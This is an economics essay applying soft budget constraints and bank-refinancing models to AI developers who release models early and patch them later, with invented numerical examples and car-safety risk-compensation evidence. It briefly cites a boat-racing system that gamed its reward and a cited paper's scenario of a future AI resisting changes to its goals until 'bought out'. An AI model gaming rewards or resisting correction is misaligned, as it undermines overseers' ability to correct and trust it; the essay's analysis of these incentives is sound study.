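# Soft budget constraints and the incentive to release AI systems first and fix them later

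## What a soft budget constraint is and where it appears in an AI release

An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone to cover its losses if it fails, though nobody has contracted to do so. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea in the 1970s to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year and stay open. Economists have since applied it to banks, local governments and public research. Managers of such an organisation have less reason to be careful, because a bad decision will probably not close it. Under a hard budget constraint, a bad decision might close the organisation, because it has to shrink or stop if it cannot cover its own losses.

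A company that can still change an AI model after releasing it is in a comparable position. It can patch the model to correct a defect, roll it back to an earlier version or withdraw it by ending all access. A company confident in these remedies may spend less on care, meaning the specification, testing and delay before release that make a harmful defect less likely. Whether that is a mistake depends largely on who bears the losses when a defect gets through.

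### Kornai's loss-making firms

In 1968 the Hungarian government began a reform that gave managers more freedom and told them to pursue profit. Kornai noticed that losses still did not hurt firms, because the state covered their deficits and they kept operating. He first presented the idea in lectures in Stockholm in 1976. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) traced the pattern through Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the socialist countries that had pioneered market reforms. Market economies have soft budget constraints too. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) includes the American rescues of savings-and-loan institutions and of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management as examples, though Maskin and Xu think the effect is weaker where many separate parties make the economic decisions.

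A state can rescue a firm without paying it a direct subsidy. In *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe* (the Polish version of a 2014 essay), Kornai says the state can also write off the firm's debt, change the tax law in its favour, lend to it when no bank would, or raise the official price of what it sells.

Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, stresses that the trouble starts when organisations come to count on rescue and act accordingly. A rescue alone does not make a constraint soft. Vahabi (2001), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, likewise reads the term as referring to a recurrent practice, and complains that economists have used it loosely. In Kornai's 1986 account, softness rises with the manager's subjective probability that somebody else will cover the excess spending, so it depends on beliefs held before any loss occurs. A firm can therefore have a soft constraint without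 ever having been rescued, if its managers have watched the state save others in the same trouble. The constraint is hard if managers fully expect the firm to go under, even if help arrives at the last minute.

Kornai also thought that organisations overreach because the drive to expand comes from inside them, while restraint mostly comes from outside. A firm that wants long-run profit ought to restrain itself, but in good times it often doesn't, because its managers believe they must grow to keep their place among rivals. After a disaster, they stay cautious for about as long as they remember it. Kornai was writing about investment booms, but his description would fit a race to release software just as well.

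### Help that nobody would have promised in advance

Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland gave the scheme its general form in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003). It has two parties, an organisation with its own budget and a rescuer, which they call the supporting organisation, that is ready to cover all or part of the first party's deficit.

The rescuer's motives vary. A lender may put in more money because that is the only way to get back some of what it has already lent, a motive that Mathias Dewatripont and Maskin formalized in a 1995 refinancing model. A government may fear unemployment or lost votes, or feel a paternal responsibility for a firm it owns. It may also worry about spillovers, since a firm that stops paying its suppliers can leave them unable to pay theirs. Officials may want to hide an earlier misjudgement of their own, and some take bribes.

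In all these cases the rescuer wants to help only ex post, after the failure. Ex ante, before the organisation made its choices, the same rescuer would have preferred to rule out helping. Insurance is different because the insurer agrees in advance to pay for a fire, charges a premium and can insist on sprinklers. It still faces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, but it can set its terms with that in mind. A rescuer under a soft budget constraint has collected no premium and set no terms, and the organisation has already made the careless decision by the time anyone asks the rescuer for help.

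Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, builds the timing into his definition: a constraint is soft whenever an enterprise can extract more money ex post than would have seemed efficient ex ante. He illustrates it with a simplified model by Ilya Segal that comes close to the problem of skipped testing. A monopolist can make an investment that lowers its costs, and to keep things simple the investment is free. With it, the firm earns a profit π₁. Without it, the firm runs at a loss (π₀ < 0), but the public still gains a surplus S if production continues. A government that cares about this surplus will pay a subsidy sooner than let production stop. If the firm can bargain for a fraction λ of S, it does better to skip the investment whenever

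π₀ + λS > π₁.

In an invented example, the investment would bring the firm a profit of 10, going without it would mean a loss of 5, and the firm can command half of a surplus of 40. Skipping the investment then yields −5 + 20 = 15, which is more than 10, so the firm turns down a free improvement because making a loss lets it claim part of the surplus. This stops working when there are many producers, because the government needs only some of them to have invested, and a firm that held back may well get nothing. The model suggests that an AI developer has more reason to count on rescue when its customers have no alternative supplier.

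Vahabi objects that models of this kind change Kornai's concept. Kornai meant an observed regularity in how managers behave under particular institutions, while the later theorists treat the constraint as something a profit-maximising firm chooses. The dispute affects what an investigator should look for inside a developer. If the behaviour is strategic, somebody has weighed the saving against the likely rescue. If Kornai is right, nobody need have made that calculation, and a team that fixed its last three bad launches with patches plans the next one the same way.

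Softness can also be defended. Maskin and Xu distinguish two readings of it. In the mainstream reading, the funder cannot hold to its original plan, while in the other, softness is a tool against moral hazard. They prefer the first, partly because a substantial empirical literature supports it. The second is still relevant to AI, since a developer that expected ruin after every admitted fault would have good reason to hide its faults. Vahabi adds that soft constraints are efficient for developing innovations according to one branch of the theory of incomplete contracts. But Maskin cites work in which Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu attribute the Soviet Union's poor record in new technology to soft constraints. These results come from models with different assumptions, and they don't settle whether softness helps or harms innovation at an AI company.

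### Incomplete contracts and planned iteration

Leaving part of the work for later can be sensible, and economists explain why with the theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance, and hardly anyone can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete contract omits what each party must do if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties may not have thought of a hurricane, or they may have judged a clause about it not worth drafting. In other cases a clause would be useless because a court would have no affordable way to verify what happened.

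Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same limits when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour and so determines what it learns to do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, since no designer can foresee every situation.

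Most of the contract gaps that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list are regrettable, but planned renegotiation is an exception. Parties who expect to know more later may leave terms open on purpose, even when they could write them down today. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the AI counterpart "planned iteration on rewards", in which the designer puts off decisions about the reward until learning more. They think this is a natural choice for AI, but they warn that a developer may release a misaligned system, one whose rewards differ from what people actually value, when delay would have brought better information.

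They do not connect that choice with soft budgets. Their section on renegotiation deals with hold-up, where one party uses the other's need for a change to demand a better deal. The party making the demand is a future AI system that can resist changes to its goals, and its designers might have to "buy out" the system before it would accept a new reward function. Under a soft budget constraint, the developer gains from renegotiation, and whoever covers the developer's failure loses. Applying Kornai's idea to an AI release therefore extends both lines of work, and it needs checking wherever the cases differ.

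### Who takes which part in a release

The organisation that expects rescue may be the developer as a whole or only the team that decides on the release. Four parties could rescue it.

| Possible rescuer | What the rescue consists of | Why the party may step in once the model is out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own repair team | Engineers patch the model or roll it back, on a budget that the release team does not answer for | The company has already spent the money, and customers depend on the product |
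| Users | They check outputs, work around faults and keep paying | Moving to another product costs them more than putting up with this one |
| Investors | They supply fresh capital after a costly failure | They hope to recover what they have already put in |
| The state | It supplies money or contracts, or goes easy on penalties | Officials fear the effects on other firms or on public services |

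Investors and the state best fit Kornai's account of a rescuer. He describes the applicant as dependent on the goodwill of a stronger provider. Investors and the state can refuse, and both have refused to rescue firms in other industries.

The repair team is a less obvious fit because it belongs to the developer, so the company pays for the repair whichever team did the damage. But a soft constraint can exist inside an organisation whose own constraint is hard. Vahabi notes that one could look for the syndrome among the branches of a multinational firm, and the same reasoning applies to two departments. If the release team wins praise for an early launch while the clean-up cost falls on another team's budget, the release team has a soft constraint because of a problem in the company's internal accounting. If the company has instead planned the repair work, priced it and charged it to the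 product, this is closer to insurance, or to planned iteration as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it.

Users are the hardest case. No single user has power over the developer, and most never decide to rescue anyone but put up with faults because leaving is a nuisance. Some of the people a model harms are not users and have no relationship with the developer to end. Economists would call their harm an externality, a loss that falls on someone outside the decision. It weakens the incentive to take care much as rescue does, but a remedy aimed at rescuers will not reduce it, because a lender can at least try to promise not to lend again, while nobody can make bystanders promise to stop absorbing harm.

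Applying the word "failure" to an AI release is a larger stretch. Kornai meant an organisation in serious financial trouble, whereas a defective model may embarrass a developer, or injure people, without bringing the developer close to bankruptcy. In both cases, though, someone makes a choice expecting others to deal with the consequences, and once the choice has gone wrong, those others find that they lose less by helping than by refusing.

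### When less testing is efficient

Not every early release is careless. A developer that pays for all the harm a defect causes, as well as the repair, has no soft budget constraint. If it gets better at repairing models, defects cost it less, so it is rational for it to spend less on preventing them.

Some invented figures show the difference. A round of testing costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a harmful defect from 20 to 10 per cent. If a defect costs $50 million in harm and repair together, the testing saves $5 million on average and is worth doing. Now suppose the developer learns to repair such defects within hours, which cuts the total cost of a defect to $20 million. The same testing then saves only $2 million on average, less than it costs. A developer that would pay the full $20 million is right to skip the testing, and nobody else is worse off.

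If the total cost is still $50 million but the developer pays only $20 million of it, with users, investors and other people absorbing the rest, the test saves the developer an expected $2 million. The test costs $3 million, so the developer skips it, even though skipping it costs everyone together an expected $5 million.

A developer that spends x on care faces a private cost of x + s·p(x)·L, where p(x) is the chance of a defect, L is the total loss from one and s is the share of that loss the developer bears. Fast repair lowers L, and rescue lowers s. Either one reduces the developer's expected loss from testing less, but only a fall in L reduces the value of testing to everybody else.

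The two developers that skipped the test look the same from outside. Each released early, and each could truthfully say that it had compared the cost of testing with the cost of a defect. Telling them apart requires working out the total cost of a defect and who would pay each part of it. The developer's spending on repair does not show this, because a company may pay its engineers well to fix a model within a day and still pay nothing for the harm the model did in the meantime.

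## Checking whether the threat to withdraw a poor release is credible

A company that wants its release team to take more care could announce that it will withdraw any model that proves defective. But by the time anyone finds a defect, the company has paid for the training and customers are using the model, so repairing it may well be better for the business than withdrawing it. If the team can foresee this, the announcement won't make it take more care.

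Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, worked out when a threat of this kind is credible, using a model of banks and entrepreneurs. The bank in their model cares only about profit, yet it still pays to finish projects that it would have rejected had it known their quality at the start.

### How a bank ends up financing a bad project

The model has three periods. In period 0, an entrepreneur with no money of her own signs a loan contract with a bank. The project runs in period 1 and continues into period 2 if it isn't finished. It needs one unit of capital each period it runs and brings in money only on completion. A good project takes one period and a poor one takes two. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank knows only the probability α that a project is good, and learns the truth after it has spent the first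 unit.

The bank has all the bargaining power, so it takes all the returns it can observe. The entrepreneur keeps what the bank can't observe, such as perks, experience and a better reputation. Dewatripont and Maskin focus on the case where an entrepreneur with a poor project gains if the bank lets her finish it and loses if the bank stops her halfway, perhaps because setting it up took effort.

At the start of period 2, a bank with a poor project on its hands can stop and accept a loss of 1. Or it can lend a second unit and collect Π, the expected return on the finished project after the bank's own supervision costs, which leaves it with Π − 2. Refinancing is better whenever

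Π − 2 > −1, which means Π > 1.

The first unit no longer affects the decision, because the bank has already spent it. But the project needed a return of 2 to repay the bank in full. If Π lies between 1 and 2, the bank finishes the project even though it regrets having started it.

A clause forbidding a second loan doesn't help, because after period 1 both sides would gain from dropping it and can renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin also doubt that legal penalties would deter the entrepreneur, since the bank may need her to complete the project. A company that threatened to dismiss the engineers who built a defective model would have the same difficulty if only those engineers knew how to repair it.

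### Why two banks refinance less than one

Now suppose two banks have one unit of capital each. The first bank has nothing left to lend after period 1, so the entrepreneur has to get her second unit from the other bank, which will want a share of the return.

Sharing the return makes a poor project worth less because the first bank supervises it less. Supervision during period 1 raises the probability a that the project eventually pays R rather than zero, but it has a cost ψ(a) that rises faster as a increases. A sole bank keeps all of R, so it supervises until the marginal cost equals R, or ψ′(a) = R. With two banks, the second must receive 1/a if the project succeeds to recover its one unit on average. The first bank keeps only the remainder, so it stops earlier, where ψ′(a) = R − 1/a.

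Suppose R is 3 and the second bank expects the project to succeed half the time. It will ask to be repaid 2 if the project succeeds. Raising the chance of success by ten percentage points is then worth 0.3 to a sole bank but 0.1 to the first of two banks. The second bank can't see how closely the first one supervises, but it can guess that the first has less reason to supervise, so it asks for a larger share, which weakens the first bank's incentive further.

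Write Π₁ for the return on a finished poor project with one bank and Π₂ for the lower return with two. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, if the banks lend at all, the two arrangements lead to different projects exactly when

Π₁ > 1 > Π₂.

In that range, a sole bank finances good and poor projects alike and refinances the poor ones. Two banks would not refinance, so entrepreneurs with poor projects don't apply. Splitting the capital deters them only because it makes refinancing less profitable. If both returns are below 1, the threat to stop is credible even with one bank, and if both are above 1, it isn't credible with one bank or two.

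Dewatripont and Maskin then let many small investors form banks of any size. Small banks drive out large ones when Π₁ > 1 > Π₂, because only large banks attract poor projects. When even small banks would refinance poor projects, large banks drive out small ones because they supervise better. Size here means available capital, so a large bank that has lent out all its capital is almost as tough on poor projects as a small one.

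Maskin and Xu describe a model by Huang and Xu that gets a similar result without supervision. Two financiers each have private information about the best way to finish a project, and each would gain by misreporting it. So they can't reliably agree on the better plan, and closing the project may be better than picking a plan at random.

### The refinancing decision in numbers

The figures in this table are invented. A good project returns 1.5. If a poor project is refinanced, it returns 1.2 with one bank and 0.9 with two.

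| Outcome | Banks | Entrepreneur | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Poor project, finished with one bank | 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Poor project, finished with two banks | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Poor project, stopped after period 1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

A sole bank refinances the poor project because lending one more unit brings in 1.2. The project as a whole is still wasteful, since it uses 2 units and yields only 1.7, including the entrepreneur's private gain. The bank earns 0.5 on each good project and loses 0.8 on each poor one, so it breaks even when 0.5α = 0.8(1 − α), where α is the share of applicants with good projects. This gives α of about 62 per cent. Below that share, the bank lends to nobody, even entrepreneurs with good projects.

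With two banks, a second unit would bring in only 0.9, so nobody lends it. An entrepreneur with a poor project expects to lose 0.2 and stays away. The banks earn 0.5 on every loan they make, even if good projects are rare. (The 0.9 is a simplification. In the paper's equations, a first bank that can't make refinancing pay has no reason to supervise at all, and the return drops to zero, which leads to the same decision.)

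The threat doesn't have to be certain to deter the entrepreneur. If she puts the chance of rescue at r, a poor project is worth 0.5r − 0.2(1 − r) to her, which is positive once r passes 29 per cent. The bank therefore has to convince her that there is at least a 71 per cent chance it will stop her project.

### When care decides the outcome

So far the entrepreneur has been unable to change her project, whereas a developer can affect how a release turns out by deciding how much to test it. Dewatripont and Maskin sketch a variant closer to this, in which the entrepreneur's effort, hidden from the bank, determines how long the project takes. They don't solve it in full, but expect very similar results.

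Suppose that a careful entrepreneur always finishes in one period and gains 0.2, and that a careless one always needs two. If she expects the bank to rescue her, she is careless, because she gains 0.5 that way and only 0.2 by being careful. If she expects the bank to stop her, she is careful, because she would lose 0.2 by being careless. She now prefers carelessness only if the chance of rescue is above 57 per cent. This threshold is higher than before because her alternative is now careful work, which gains her more than staying away.

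A sole bank could pay her a bonus for finishing early, though two banks get the same care without one. The bonus would have to be at least 0.3 to make care as attractive to her as rescue, and the bank could afford that on a project returning 1.5. If a good project returned only 1.2, the bank would lose 0.1 on each loan after paying the bonus. Dewatripont and Maskin warn that a reward may make lending unattractive for this reason.

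Unlike effort in this variant, testing an AI model lowers the chance of a harmful defect without removing it. To allow for that, the example must assume that a careless release that happens to turn out well is also worth 0.5 to the team. Care then lowers the team's payoff by 0.3, while being stopped lowers it by 0.7, from 0.5 to -0.2. A credible threat therefore makes care worthwhile only if care cuts the chance of a bad release by more than 0.3/0.7, or about 43 percentage points. A round of testing that cuts the chance from 20 to 10 per cent falls far short. For that testing to be worthwhile, withdrawal would have to lower the team's payoff by 3, more than four times as much. So a company's threat to withdraw a release can be entirely believable and still change behaviour little, because each extra test reduces the risk only slightly.

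### From loans to AI models

The economic model most like an AI release is the model of research projects in Qian and Xu (1998), *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*. As Maskin and Xu describe it, nobody knows at the start what a project will cost. The funder pays for research, during which the innovator learns whether the project is cheap or expensive. The funder then pays for development without yet knowing which it is. An expensive project needs a third payment before it can earn anything.

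Suppose research costs 2, development costs 3, and expected revenue is 7. Expensive projects also need extra work costing 4. A cheap project makes a profit of 2. An expensive one loses 2 overall, but once the funder has spent the first 5, it is worth paying another 4 to collect 7. An innovator who learns that his project is expensive will still continue if he expects the funder to pay for the extra work, because he benefits personally from finishing. Otherwise, he gives up before development starts.

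For an AI model, the first payment corresponds to training, the second to preparing and launching the product, and the third to repairing it. A credible threat to withdraw a poor release would have most of its effect before the launch, when a team that has found a serious problem decides whether to stop. The threat becomes less credible once users have built the model into their work, because repair then protects more revenue.

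*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident-response framework for the most capable AI models, predicts that developers will be reluctant to restrict access to a released model because doing so may harm the company and because of coordination problems. As a result, they are likely to invest too little in the means of restricting access and to set too high a bar for using them. This forecast doesn't measure how often developers have kept a model running when they should have withdrawn it.

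A developer that takes its customers' inconvenience seriously will find it harder to withdraw a poor release, just as one concerned about revenue will. Similarly, in the banking model, a lender that counts the entrepreneur's gain as well as its own profit refinances whenever the two together exceed 1. If a finished poor project returned 0.9 to a sole bank, a profit-seeking bank would stop it, but adding the entrepreneur's 0.5 gives 1.4, so a lender that counted both would refinance it.

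The threat to withdraw a poor AI release is more believable than the bank's threat to stop a poor project, because a developer can often roll back to the previous version and keep many of its customers, whereas a stopped project in the banking model is worth nothing. In the numerical example, finishing a poor project leaves a sole bank only 0.2 better off than stopping it, so a rollback that saved more than 0.2 would be the better choice. But a rollback would deter a careless team only if the team also lost by it, and a team that keeps its bonus and tries again next month has been rescued.

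The company may also have a better use for its money and engineers. Maskin and Xu report a model by Berglöf and Roland in which a bank stops refinancing bad projects if the available new ones are good enough, even though refinancing would be profitable. A developer with a promising successor nearly ready has a similar reason to abandon a troubled model. The threat is harder to believe if the developer has idle engineers and plenty of cash.

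### When the developer is its own rescuer

Dewatripont and Maskin's result depends on the entrepreneur and the bank being separate parties. The entrepreneur knows something the bank doesn't, and she gains from a project on which the bank loses. A single founder who knew everything, made every decision and took all the gains and losses would compare 1.7 with 2 and never begin. An AI company that trains, releases and repairs its own models can look like that founder from the outside.

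Inside the company, though, the release team usually knows better than senior management where testing was limited. The banking model applies to the extent that this is true. Someone judging a release would need to know who had the test results and when, and what those who approved it stood to lose if management later withdrew the system.

A release team may also have a say in whether the model stays up. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Li in which refinancing goes ahead if either the bank or the entrepreneur wants it. Suppose that finishing a poor project costs the bank a further 1 and returns 0.9, so the bank would save 0.1 by stopping. The entrepreneur is 0.7 better off if she finishes, so the bank would have to pay her that much to give up. Since this is more than it would save, the bank finishes the project. A company whose product team can block a withdrawal is in the same position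 as the bank, and may keep running a model that loses money even without counting past training costs.

A company that releases one model after another might make its threat to withdraw a poor release credible by building a reputation for withdrawing such releases even when repairing them would be profitable. Maskin concedes that the existing economic models assume that reputation fails and don't explain why. Whether it would work for an actual developer is an open question. A past withdrawal that clearly cost the company money would be better evidence that the threat is credible than any calculation about a single release.

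### When repair is cheap

In the banking model, the second period costs as much as the first, but patching an AI system may cost a tiny fraction of what training it did. This difference changes the result more than any other between the banking model and AI. Suppose that finishing the poor project costs 0.1 instead of a full unit. The project still yields 1.7, now at a total cost of 1.1, so the bank and the entrepreneur together gain 0.6. A careful project gains them 0.7. Carelessness therefore reduces their joint gain by 0.1, compared with 1.0 when finishing cost a full unit and the poor project lost them 0.3.

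A threat to withdraw such a release is neither credible nor desirable, because the company would give up a product worth 1.2 to avoid spending 0.1.

That holds only if the defect does little damage before the patch arrives. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a poor project is only slow, so their equations don't include harm to outsiders. If that harm were 0.7 here, the release would make everyone together worse off by 0.1, but the company would still gain by patching and keeping the product.

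### The cost of a hard constraint

A company that can't make its threat credible can instead check more before it commits any money. Qian and Xu argue that a funder unable to stop projects later will rationally screen them harder at the start. This complicates the claim that expected rescue leads to less testing, because the team may test less while the company, knowing it will never withdraw the model, adds reviews and approvals.

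Qian and Xu consider such screening an inferior substitute because it delays innovation and rejects promising projects. According to Maskin and Xu, it works relatively well where people already understand the technology, as in aerospace, and badly where the science is new, as it was when the Soviet Union began building computers. A review board for AI releases could check for familiar faults with some confidence, but a new capability may have faults that nobody yet knows how to test for.

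Hard constraints also have a drawback, which Dewatripont and Maskin discuss in the last part of their paper. They add a third kind of project, which takes two periods and is very profitable. Good entrepreneurs can choose between it and the ordinary quick project. After period 1, a bank can't tell a very profitable project from a poor one, since neither has produced anything.

Two outcomes are then possible in the same economy. In Proposition 5, all the banks are small and assume that any project needing a second loan is probably poor. They refuse to refinance, so good entrepreneurs choose quick projects and only poor projects are slow, which confirms the banks' assumption. This can happen however large the share of good entrepreneurs is. In Proposition 6, the banks are large and expect most slow projects to be worth finishing. Good entrepreneurs choose the slow, very profitable projects,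 and the banks accept some poor ones. This is also an equilibrium if the slow projects are profitable enough and there are enough good entrepreneurs.

Suppose there are ten entrepreneurs, eight of them good, and a very profitable project returns 3 for its two units of capital. With small banks, eight quick projects earn 0.5 each, for a total of 4. With large banks, eight very profitable projects earn 1 each and two poor ones lose 0.8 each, assuming they still return 1.2, for a total of 6.4. The soft constraint is better here, even though it funds two poor projects.

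An AI company that withdrew every model with an early fault could end up in the first position. Its teams would favour modest releases likely to work on the first day, and would avoid designs that need several rounds of correction among real users. Whether avoiding those designs is a loss depends again on harm, which the banks never had to consider. A slow project costs the bank a second loan, but a design that needs correcting in public may also harm the people who use it first.

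## Estimating how much a backstop reduces care before release

A company that would rather patch a defective release than withdraw it has less reason to test the release beforehand. The patch serves as a backstop, a safeguard that limits the damage if earlier precautions fail.

A small model gives a first estimate of how much testing falls and whether the public ends up worse off. It adds a specific relationship between testing and defects to the earlier formula for a developer's private cost. The figures are invented, and the model is not taken from a published study.

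### A model of test spending

Suppose a developer spends x million dollars on testing. With no testing, the chance of a harmful defect is p₀. Each extra million removes the same proportion of the remaining chance, which leaves p₀·e^(−kx), where k measures how well testing works. Here L is only the developer's own loss from a defect, including repairs, lost customers and any compensation it pays. H is the total loss to everyone, including the developer.

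The developer minimises

x + p₀·e^(−kx)·L.

It stops testing when another dollar of tests would save only a dollar of expected loss, so that k·p₀·e^(−kx)·L = 1. This gives

x = ln(k·p₀·L)/k.

At that point the chance of a defect is 1/(kL), and the developer's expected loss is 1/k whatever L is. If a patch makes defects five times cheaper for the developer, it cuts testing until they are five times as likely. (The formula holds only while k·p₀·L is above 1. Below that, testing doesn't pay and the developer does none.)

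Let p₀ be 50 per cent and k be 0.5 per $1 million, so that each million spent removes about 39 per cent of the remaining chance. The table compares a release that nobody can patch with two kinds of patch.

| | No patch | Patch that mainly protects the developer | Patch that protects everyone in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own loss from a defect (L) | $100m | $20m | $20m |
| Everyone's loss from a defect (H) | $200m | $100m | $40m |
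| Test spending | $6.44m | $3.22m | $3.22m |
| Chance of a defect | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected harm to everyone | $4m | $10m | $4m |
| Test spending plus expected harm | $10.44m | $13.22m | $7.22m |

The patch in the middle column leads the developer to halve its test spending, and expected harm rises from $4 million to $10 million. If the developer had kept testing as before, the patch would have halved expected harm to $2 million. The patch in the last column leads to the same cut in testing, but expected harm stays at $4 million and the total cost falls.

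Expected harm in this model is H/(kL), so a patch raises expected harm when it reduces the developer's loss, L, by a larger percentage than the total loss, H. That could easily happen with an AI model, since a quick rollback may keep customers from leaving but doesn't repay a user who already lost money by following the model's bad advice. If the developer bore the whole loss, L would equal H and expected harm would be 1/k, or $2 million, regardless of the patch.

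A patch can lower total cost even when it raises expected harm. If it cuts the developer's loss to $20 million, total cost is lower than without a patch as long as everyone's loss falls below about $72 million. Between $40 million and $72 million, the public can expect more harm, but the developer saves more on testing than the extra harm costs. Whether that is acceptable depends on who suffers the harm and whether money can make up for it.

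Overconfidence in the patch raises expected harm. Suppose the developer expects a patch to cut its own loss to $20 million and tests accordingly, but the patch does not work and everyone's loss stays at $200 million. The chance of a defect is still 10 per cent, so expected harm is $20 million, five times what it was when nobody expected a patch.

These results also depend on the assumed link between spending and defects. Suppose instead that the chance of a defect halves each time the developer doubles its test spending, again starting from 2 per cent. The patch in the middle column then raises expected harm from $4 million to only about $4.5 million. A developer could roughly estimate the right curve from its own records by checking how quickly the number of serious defects found falls over successive rounds of testing.

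### What happened when cars became safer

The model assumes that developers calculate exactly and respond in full. The best-known evidence on how people respond to a safeguard comes from cars. In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and several other devices. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them.

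Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested this estimate in 1975 on American accident data from 1947 to 1972. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that Peltzman used the years before regulation to project what death rates would have been without it, allowing for factors including income, alcohol, speed and young drivers. He found that regulation had not lowered the death rate. In his figures over time, but not in his comparison across places, the devices seemed to have saved some people inside cars but increased pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

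Peltzman's explanation was risk compensation, which means that people take more risks in response to a safeguard. Drivers trade safety against what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A safer car lets a driver have more intensity at the same risk, so the driver chooses more of it. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* gives a simple version in which intensity equals the car's safety multiplied by the risk the driver accepts. The driver's satisfaction equals intensity multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident. The best choice is then a 50 per cent risk, however safe the car is, so doubling the car's safety doubles the intensity and leaves the risk unchanged. This complete offset results from the chosen formula, as does the constant 1/k in the care model, and LibreTexts warns that the size of the effect can't be determined from theory alone.

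Peltzman was most confident in his finding that the death rate had not changed, according to a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). That finding did not hold up well. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructs his equations for the trend over time and finds them unstable. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) studied 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that regulation prevented about 37,000 deaths in four years. It also found that the regulated cars had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more.

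Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and found some offsetting, but the devices' direct benefit was much larger. Vrolix also reviews studies of laws that made drivers wear seat belts. After Britain introduced its law in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers had fallen by 23 per cent, while deaths had risen by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. They cautioned that something else might have caused the increases. Evans and Graham, using data from all 50 American states, found a benefit to car occupants close to what engineers had predicted. They also found more deaths among cyclists and pedestrians in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offence. Garbacz himself later found offsetting in New Zealand. But in Newfoundland,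 researchers who observed drivers before and after a seat belt law saw no change in their speed or following distance.

Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work". In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he says that his critics accept the theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size in particular cases. But *Give PrEP a chance*, a 2019 article on HIV prevention, says his results have since been proven wrong and questions whether the concept is useful at all.

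The argument over the size of the effect may not end soon. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most research on car safety can't separate what a device does from how drivers respond to it. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, and laboratory tests remove the danger drivers would respond to. State or national totals avoid these faults but are useful for only a few questions. This criticism applies to studies that found no compensation as well as to some that found it.

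On balance, the evidence supports a partial response to a backstop more than a complete one. Research on other safeguards supports the same conclusion. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people came closer to a partner wearing a mask, but described the compensation as partial at best.

A developer that can patch its system can test less and still cause less expected harm than one that can't patch. In the care model, this is true of the patch that mainly protects the developer as long as the developer cuts its testing by less than about $1.4 million, which is about 44% of the $3.2 million cut the model predicts.

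### Conditions that make compensation likely

James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, tried to work out when people compensate for a safeguard. According to Vrolix's summary, they are likely to do so if they notice the safeguard, if it affects them (by making them feel safer, for instance), if they have something to gain by behaving differently, and if nobody controls their behaviour tightly.

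A team releasing an AI model knows whether it can roll the model back, and being able to do so probably makes a launch feel less dangerous. The team may also gain a lot by launching before a rival. The first three conditions therefore suggest that it would compensate more readily than an ordinary driver. The fourth depends on the company, which can allow or forbid the team to shorten the test plan.

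Some of the road research suggests a weaker response. Drivers seem to compensate more for devices that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than for devices that only reduce injuries, such as airbags. One explanation is that drivers get more feedback from brakes, which they feel at every corner, than from airbags, which they feel only in a crash. A patch resembles an airbag because it limits damage after something has gone wrong. But a software team may use its patches every week, so it gets much more feedback from them than a driver does from an airbag.

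Motor racing shows that people can respond to a safety device by taking much more risk, even when the device reduces injuries without preventing accidents. After NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint, serious injuries almost disappeared but the number of accidents per race rose, according to a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison quoted on Econlib. Going slightly faster improves a racing driver's chance of winning, but saves a commuter only a minute or two. An AI developer in a close race with a competitor probably has incentives more like the racing driver's.

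Compensation can also take time. Vrolix describes the opposite case of Sweden in 1967, when traffic switched from the left side of the road to the right. Drivers felt less safe and took more care, and deaths and injuries fell sharply, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. If developers adjust as gradually to a new backstop, they may test the first release after it arrives about as much as before. The effect would appear several releases later, once they had seen their patches work.

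### Compensating with a more powerful release

A developer that trusts its safeguards can test less, or it can test as much as before and release something more dangerous. A model that people have debated in connection with catastrophic AI risk isolates the second response. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

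P = e^(−C/S),

so twice as much safety work allows twice as much capability at the same risk.

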